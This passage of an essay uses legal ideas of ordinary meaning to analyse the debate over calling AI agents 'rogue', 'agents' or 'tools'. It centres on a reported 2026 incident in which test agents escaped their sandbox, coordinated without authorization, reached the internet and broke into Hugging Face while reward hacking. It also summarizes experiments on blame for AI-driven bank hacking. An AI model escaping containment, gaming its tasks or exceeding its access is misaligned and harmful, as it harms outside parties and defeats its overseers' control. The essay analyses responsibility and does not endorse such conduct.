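Newsom wants to know what ordinary people mean by "landscaping" mainly for legal reasons. In 1931 the US Supreme Court heard the case of William McBoyle, who had been convicted over a stolen airplane under a law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines. The law covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle", and an airplane propels itself. But the Court overturned his conviction. Justice Holmes wrote that the law should warn people "in language that the common world will understand", and that "vehicle" makes most people think of something that runs on land.

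The argument from fair notice is that because the state can punish people who break its rules, they should be able to find out what the rules are without asking an expert. This supports ordinary meaning only when the rule is addressed to ordinary people. Safety standards for brakes are addressed to car makers, who would be badly served if a judge read "service brake" as a layperson would. Strictly, fair notice favors the meaning familiar to the people who have to obey the rule. It also matters less when nobody breaks the rule unknowingly. The road safety agency's reading of "driver" was surprising, but Google had asked for it in advance.

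The other main argument for ordinary meaning is that it limits judges. Voters elect a legislature to make the law, and a judge who may redefine its words can make a different law. For this reason, the Federal Circuit wouldn't consider Thaler's claim that patents for machine inventions would encourage innovation. It quoted the Supreme Court in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which said that once the meaning of a statute is plain, "our job is at an end."

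That limit is looser than it sounds. In *Bostock* itself, the justices had to decide whether firing someone for being gay is discrimination because of sex. The majority and the dissenters all appealed to the statute's ordinary meaning but reached opposite conclusions. Judges can also choose which words to look up and which dictionary to use. Still, a judge who has to defend her reading as what the words mean has less freedom than one who only has to argue that it would be a good idea.

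Neither argument carries over to philosophy or science. Readers aren't punished for misunderstanding what Chisholm meant by "agent", and he could explain it on the first page. Philosophers who write about "choice" aren't bound to apply a legislature's wording, and scientists are supposed to change their definitions when they find better ones. A weaker reason does carry over, and it applies to anyone whose words reach people who won't see the definition. A company that tells its customers they are "in control" of a program owes them fair warning for much the same reason that Congress owed it to McBoyle.

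Legal rulings on what a word means carry little weight outside the law. In 1893 the US Supreme Court held that tomatoes were vegetables for tariff purposes, because people serve them with dinner rather than for dessert. Importers had to pay the duty on vegetables, but botanists continued to classify the tomato as a fruit.

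## Whether blame and risk depend on the word

A court can end an argument about a word by ruling on it, but most arguments about AI agents never reach a court. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Many headlines said that AI agents had "gone rogue". In August, Ahmed (2026) asked in *Going rogue* whether it was time to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people. By autumn, officials, columnists and scholars were debating the question in public, and many of them thought the phrase "gone rogue" excused OpenAI.

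### Tools, elephants and waves

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. According to Reuters' *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*, he told an audience in Austin that he would resist describing agents as things that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, also quotes him as saying, "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct." He didn't object to the phrase "agentic AI" as a name for a new kind of tool.

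Reporters were hearing much the same. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), an advice column by Anika Collier Navaroli, quotes a warning from the Associated Press that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". The agency wants reporters to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. Navaroli compares the agents to a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after learning on an earlier vacation that the password was just a last name and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment. The comparison gives good reason to distrust the dramatic phrases, but it doesn't support the warning about "want" and "understand", because the child wanted to play a game and understood how the password worked.

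In Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026), a scholar of technology law writes that AI agents don't go rogue: "That's something only humans do." As a claim about English, this is wrong, since people also talk about rogue elephants and rogue waves. The word can mean that someone defies the people with authority over him, as a rogue police officer does, but people who call a wave rogue mean only that it is dangerous and beyond anyone's control.

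The scholar's better point is that headlines about rogue agents lead readers to infer that the companies could have done little to stop them, when the companies could have set limits. Anyone who gives software a fixed goal without saying what it may not do should expect it to try every available route. The essay names this problem after the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a boy starts what he thinks is a game on a military computer that can launch missiles.

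Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, had already made the complaint in a general form, arguing that describing AI systems as independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build or buy them for their own purposes. He uses "agency" in a strict sense that requires an intention of one's own, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He also notes that in engineering, "autonomous" used to mean only that a machine had some flexibility in how it reached a goal people had set. Most readers now associate the word with people who make their own informed decisions, so Rehak would prefer "automated driving" to "autonomous driving". That seems sensible, since engineers would lose nothing by the change.

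### Brave comrades

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went furthest in the other direction. OpenAI had published a report on the break-in, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research had published another. Patel set out to explain both in plain English in a post called *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. Olson lists some of the words he used in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*. Patel wrote that the agents formed a "conspiracy", that some "sacrificed" themselves for the rest, and that shutting one down was a form of "death". He compared one coordinating agent to Philip II of Macedon and another to Alexander the Great.

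Parmy Olson, a columnist for Bloomberg, objects that there is no evidence that any agent felt an emotion or understood what death is. OpenAI itself blamed extreme persistence, unauthorized communication and "reward hacking", or getting a good score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. Olson is most concerned that a story about conspirators makes readers forget OpenAI's part in it. The company didn't use proper safeguards, and it admits that it noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them.

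Patel replied in an addendum that he saw no value in avoiding the "language of intention, motivation and collaboration" when people would struggle to make sense of the behavior without it. Dennett defended a similar view for decades, which he called the *intentional stance*. Someone who takes this stance toward a thing predicts its behavior by working out what it ought to do, given its goals and information. Chess commentators take it toward a program when they ask what it is trying to do. The writer Robert Wright goes further in Mounk's interview *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*. He thinks that language models perform the core functions of the human mind, even though nobody needed to understand the mind to build them. If he is right, words for those functions might be more than a convenient way to describe the models.

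I think Patel is right about some of his words and wrong about others. Saying that an agent was *trying* to find the answers to its test lets us predict that it will look for another route when engineers block its current one. "It generates probable tokens" is also true, but it doesn't help us predict that. Saying that the agents were *collaborating* lets us predict that the others will soon use whatever one of them discovers. But "death" is useful only if it helps us predict something further, for example that an agent would avoid shutdown even when this did nothing for its task. Patel's guess that the agents felt frustrated doesn't help us predict their behavior either, because frustrated people often give up and OpenAI described the opposite.

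Patel relied heavily on what the agents wrote while they worked, such as "Emotional check… gut says… sacrifice." Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell suggest another way to read such lines in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*. They compare language models to traditional singers of epics, who put their poems together from stock heroes and scenes instead of memorizing them, so each performance was different. On this account, an agent that writes about sacrifice may be acting out a story it learned from human writing. The line is then poor evidence that the agent felt anything, but it may still help us predict what the agent will do next, because these performances include commands that run on real computers.

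The lawyer Rahul Matthan, in a column for Mint, praises Patel's comparison as an explanation but thinks it misleads people about motives. Many people were surprised that the agents didn't pause before doing something that anyone with a conscience would have balked at. Matthan says this surprised us only because we had been thinking of the agents as people. That is the best argument against Patel's vocabulary, because it concerns a prediction that went wrong. It counts much more against words like "loyal", which lead us to expect a conscience, than against "goal". Matthan himself uses "goal" to describe what the agents were really doing.

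Olson doesn't avoid mental words entirely either. Her column begins by saying that the agents "deceived their human overseers", but Rehak holds that AI systems can't lie or con anyone, because they would have to know the truth and depart from it on purpose. Olson may have meant only that the overseers ended up with false beliefs. If so, she was using "deceived" in a weak sense for brevity, as Patel could say he was doing with "conspiracy".

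### A frolic of his own

Suppose that the developer of the caterer's program argues like this:

1. Our program is an agent.
2. Agents answer for what they do.
3. So the program answers for the lost wedding, and we don't.

Rehak and Olson fear this argument. It equivocates, because premise 1 is true in the loose sense of "agent" used in the software industry, while premise 2 is plausible only for agents such as adult human beings. But it would fail even if the program were as much of an agent as the diner. If a van driver hurrying between deliveries knocks down a cyclist, he is to blame, and his employer will normally have to pay as well, even if it trained him carefully. And when "agent" means someone who acts on another's behalf, calling the driver an agent helps explain why the employer has to pay.

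Under this rule, a master isn't liable when his servant is on "a frolic of his own", as an English judge said in 1834. A company that says its program went rogue may be suggesting something similar, though this is only a comparison, because courts don't treat programs as employees. The comparison doesn't help OpenAI in the July case, because the agents were still trying to complete the tasks OpenAI had given them, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in an essay that The Indian Express describes. The agents were like a driver who speeds to finish his round, not one who takes the van to the beach. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that companies should be responsible for the harm their agents do, even if it is unintended, both during testing and after release.

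A company can also excuse itself by calling its program a tool. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, told The Indian Express that companies switch between calling a system autonomous and calling it a tool as it suits them, which she calls "responsibility laundering". By her account, they present the system as autonomous and surprising, and themselves as its worried guardians, when the harm is spectacular, but say that somebody misused a mere tool when the harm is mundane.

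Ferguson's hammer illustrates her point. People who make hammers are rarely liable for what other people do with them. This didn't matter in July, because OpenAI had both built the agents and set them to work. But if the caterer's program is a hammer, then the caterer wielded it, and the developer can tell her that she is responsible for the lost wedding. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls that Ferguson dissented in 2024 when the FTC penalized Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He objected to punishing a developer because other people might use a general-purpose tool to deceive. His dissent is consistent with what he said in Austin, but only because he cares about who gave the instructions, since the word "tool" applies equally well to both cases.

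Calling a program a "tool" also doesn't settle what kind of liability a company faces. According to Zweifel-Keegan, consumer protection law covers what a company's autonomous agents do, but criminal hacking law may not cover as much. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorization. If nobody at a company meant its program to break in anywhere, a prosecutor may have no one to charge, though the FTC could still act against the company.

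### Who hacked the bank accounts

Experiments can test whether people blame humans less when a program acts more independently. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five such experiments with British and American participants, all using stories about someone hacking bank accounts to make money. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far each party caused the losses, how much it was to blame, how well it could have foreseen the losses, and how likely they would have been without it.

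In the first experiment, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system does it by hacking accounts. On average, the 50 participants rated the system 80 and the user 42 for causing the losses. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the user had specified. In the most extreme version, the system decides for itself that it needs money to gain influence over society.

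| Who decided what | AI caused it | User caused it | AI to blame | User to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User set the goal and told the AI to hack | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User set the goal, AI decided to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI set the goal and decided to hack | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

People held the system more responsible when it had picked the method. Whether it had also picked the goal made no clear difference. This is surprising, because a machine that sets out to gain power sounds much more alarming than one that takes a bad shortcut.

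Next, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. When an AI told a human to hack the accounts and the human did it, participants gave the human 83 for causing the losses and the AI 57. When the AI asked only for money and the human thought of hacking, the human scored over 90 and the AI under 30. A human user who had asked an AI for the same thing had scored 51, so people don't apply quite the same standard to humans and AIs, possibly because we assume a person could have thought of robbing a bank without prompting.

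The fourth experiment bears most directly on whether a program's independence excuses the company that made it. It added a developer who either knew from testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway, or didn't test for this. Participants rated the developer about 78 for causing the losses when the user ordered the hack, and about 82 when the system came up with it. Adding the developer hardly changed their ratings of the system but lowered the user's, especially when the user had only asked for money. Participants could evidently hold a program and its maker responsible at once. But both developers had been careless, so we don't know how participants would have judged a careful one.

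In these experiments "agency" means who set the goal and who picked the means. Those are facts in the story, and people should be willing to change their minds about blame when the facts change, so the results don't show that the word "agent" excuses anyone. The fifth experiment comes closer to changing only the description. It replaces the single system with a language model that plans the hack and an "agentic tool" that carries it out. The user still asks for money, as before, but the user's score for causing the losses fell from 51 to 25. However, the new version also adds details about how the two parts worked together, and those may have made the user seem less important.

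Carro and Lagnado also mention a 2024 study in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. This partly supports Olson's worry, but seeing a mind in an AI is different from reading a particular verb about it. Ben's experiment with the two apologies would test the effect of wording alone, because both groups would know the same facts about the email. Someone could run a similar experiment with two news reports, one saying that OpenAI's agents went rogue and the other that they broke into Hugging Face during a test, and ask readers how much OpenAI should pay.

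### A truck on a hill

People convinced that these programs are only tools may relax too much. They may reason that a thing without a will can't break loose, so the agents didn't break loose and nobody lost control of them.

Something can be out of control and cause damage without having a will. A truck whose handbrake fails on a hill can roll through somebody's fence, and drivers lose control of their cars on ice every winter. OpenAI wanted its agents to work separately inside a closed test environment, but according to The Indian Express, they found ways to communicate with each other and to reach the wider internet. During that time OpenAI did not have control of them in the engineering sense, whether we call them agents or tools.

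The law scholar who wrote that only humans go rogue could accept this, having argued that the companies *could* have kept their agents in check, which is what an insurer asks about. The landlord in the earlier example controlled the heat in that sense while he was abroad and the thermostat was stuck. A company can likewise lack control in the engineering sense and be to blame for lacking it. A company that says "We lost control" is then admitting fault more than excusing itself, at least if ordinary precautions would have worked.

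Narayanan and Kapoor deny that the incidents show humans losing control of AI. They reserve that phrase for more serious cases, in which agents pursue persistent goals of their own, resist attempts to stop them, or repeatedly defeat strong safeguards. So far they see little evidence of such goals, and people were able to intervene. In 2025 they were skeptical that more capable models would necessarily escape human control, but they now admit that companies have been worse at basic precautions than they expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak ones. Their use of "losing control" is reasonable, though a reader who sees only the headline "Humans have not lost control of AI" could easily conclude that the safeguards had held.

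What to do next depends on what went wrong. OpenAI needs better security if the test environment was badly sealed, and better tasks and different training if the tasks rewarded the wrong thing. The case for slowing down AI development is much stronger if capable systems start to get past serious attempts to contain them. The artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio warns that words like "scheming" carry assumptions about intention that the behavior may not support. He is right, but "tool" also carries an assumption, that a program stays where it is put, as a hammer does. Someone who plans security on that assumption won't check whether the program has found a way out.

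### What the agents were told

According to Ferguson, people who examine the records of what the agents did often find that the agents were following instructions. He mentioned a joke in which a man tells his computer to hack a website and is horrified when it reports that it has. If an agent was following instructions, "it broke loose" is false, but it doesn't follow that the agent didn't choose anything.

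An instruction usually settles some things and leaves others open. If I send someone out for milk, I decide what she buys, but she picks the shop. The user who asked for 17 percent of her bill didn't mention the calculator, so the program chose it, at least in the weakest sense of "choose". In the first row of Carro and Lagnado's second experiment, the user told the system to hack accounts, while in the second row the user only asked for money. We could describe both systems as "carrying out instructions", but that description leaves out the difference participants cared about most.

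We have to ask what the instructions covered. Ferguson was answering a question about an attack on an Australian government website, and he claimed only that agents had followed instructions "in a lot of these circumstances". He may be right about many of them. The Hugging Face case looks different in The Indian Express's account. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tasks, some of which were practically impossible to solve as the testers had planned, so the agents tried to pass by other means. If that account is right, OpenAI told the agents to complete the tasks, but it doesn't follow that anyone told them to attack Hugging Face. Someone with the full records could check whether the instructions named that target, and whether they allowed or forbade the agents to leave the test environment.

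Even a complete set of instructions wouldn't show that a person had no choice. A burglar whose boss tells him which house to enter, by which window and at what time still chooses to go in. We think so because he could have refused. If Ben argues that a program didn't choose because it was told what to do, he must also assume that it couldn't have refused. In the ordinary sense, that isn't always true. Developers train many language models to turn down certain requests, so the same program may help with one break-in and decline to help with another. Ben can still say that refusing is just another output, but then he is relying on his view that the program has no mind, rather than on the fact that it was given instructions.

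### The questions that are left

If everyone in this dispute gave up the words "rogue", "agent", "tool" and "control", following Chalmers's method, Ferguson, Olson, Narayanan and Kapoor would find that they agree on the main practical point, that people at the companies should answer for what their programs do. They could still disagree about how much a company should pay for harm that it took every reasonable precaution to avoid, and whether anyone should be prosecuted when nobody intended a break-in. Those are moral and legal questions that also arise for careless toolmakers and careless employers.

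In the July case, blame depends mostly on what OpenAI told the agents to do, what it knew about earlier warning signs, and what it would have taken to seal the test environment properly. We can describe all of these without deciding whether the agents chose anything. Patel and Olson would still disagree about whether the agents felt frustration. Nobody currently knows how to settle that, but the answer wouldn't reduce what OpenAI owes Hugging Face, just as an employer doesn't owe less because its driver was upset.

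The danger depends on what the programs would do in other circumstances, and engineers can test some of this. They can block one route and see whether a program looks for another, add an explicit prohibition and count how often it changes the program's behavior, or cancel the task halfway through. A program that stopped when its task was canceled would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's reading of the July incident. If it carried on, or tried to prevent its operators from canceling the task, Narayanan and Kapoor would have some of the evidence they say is missing, and Ferguson would have reason to worry even if he still called the program a hammer.
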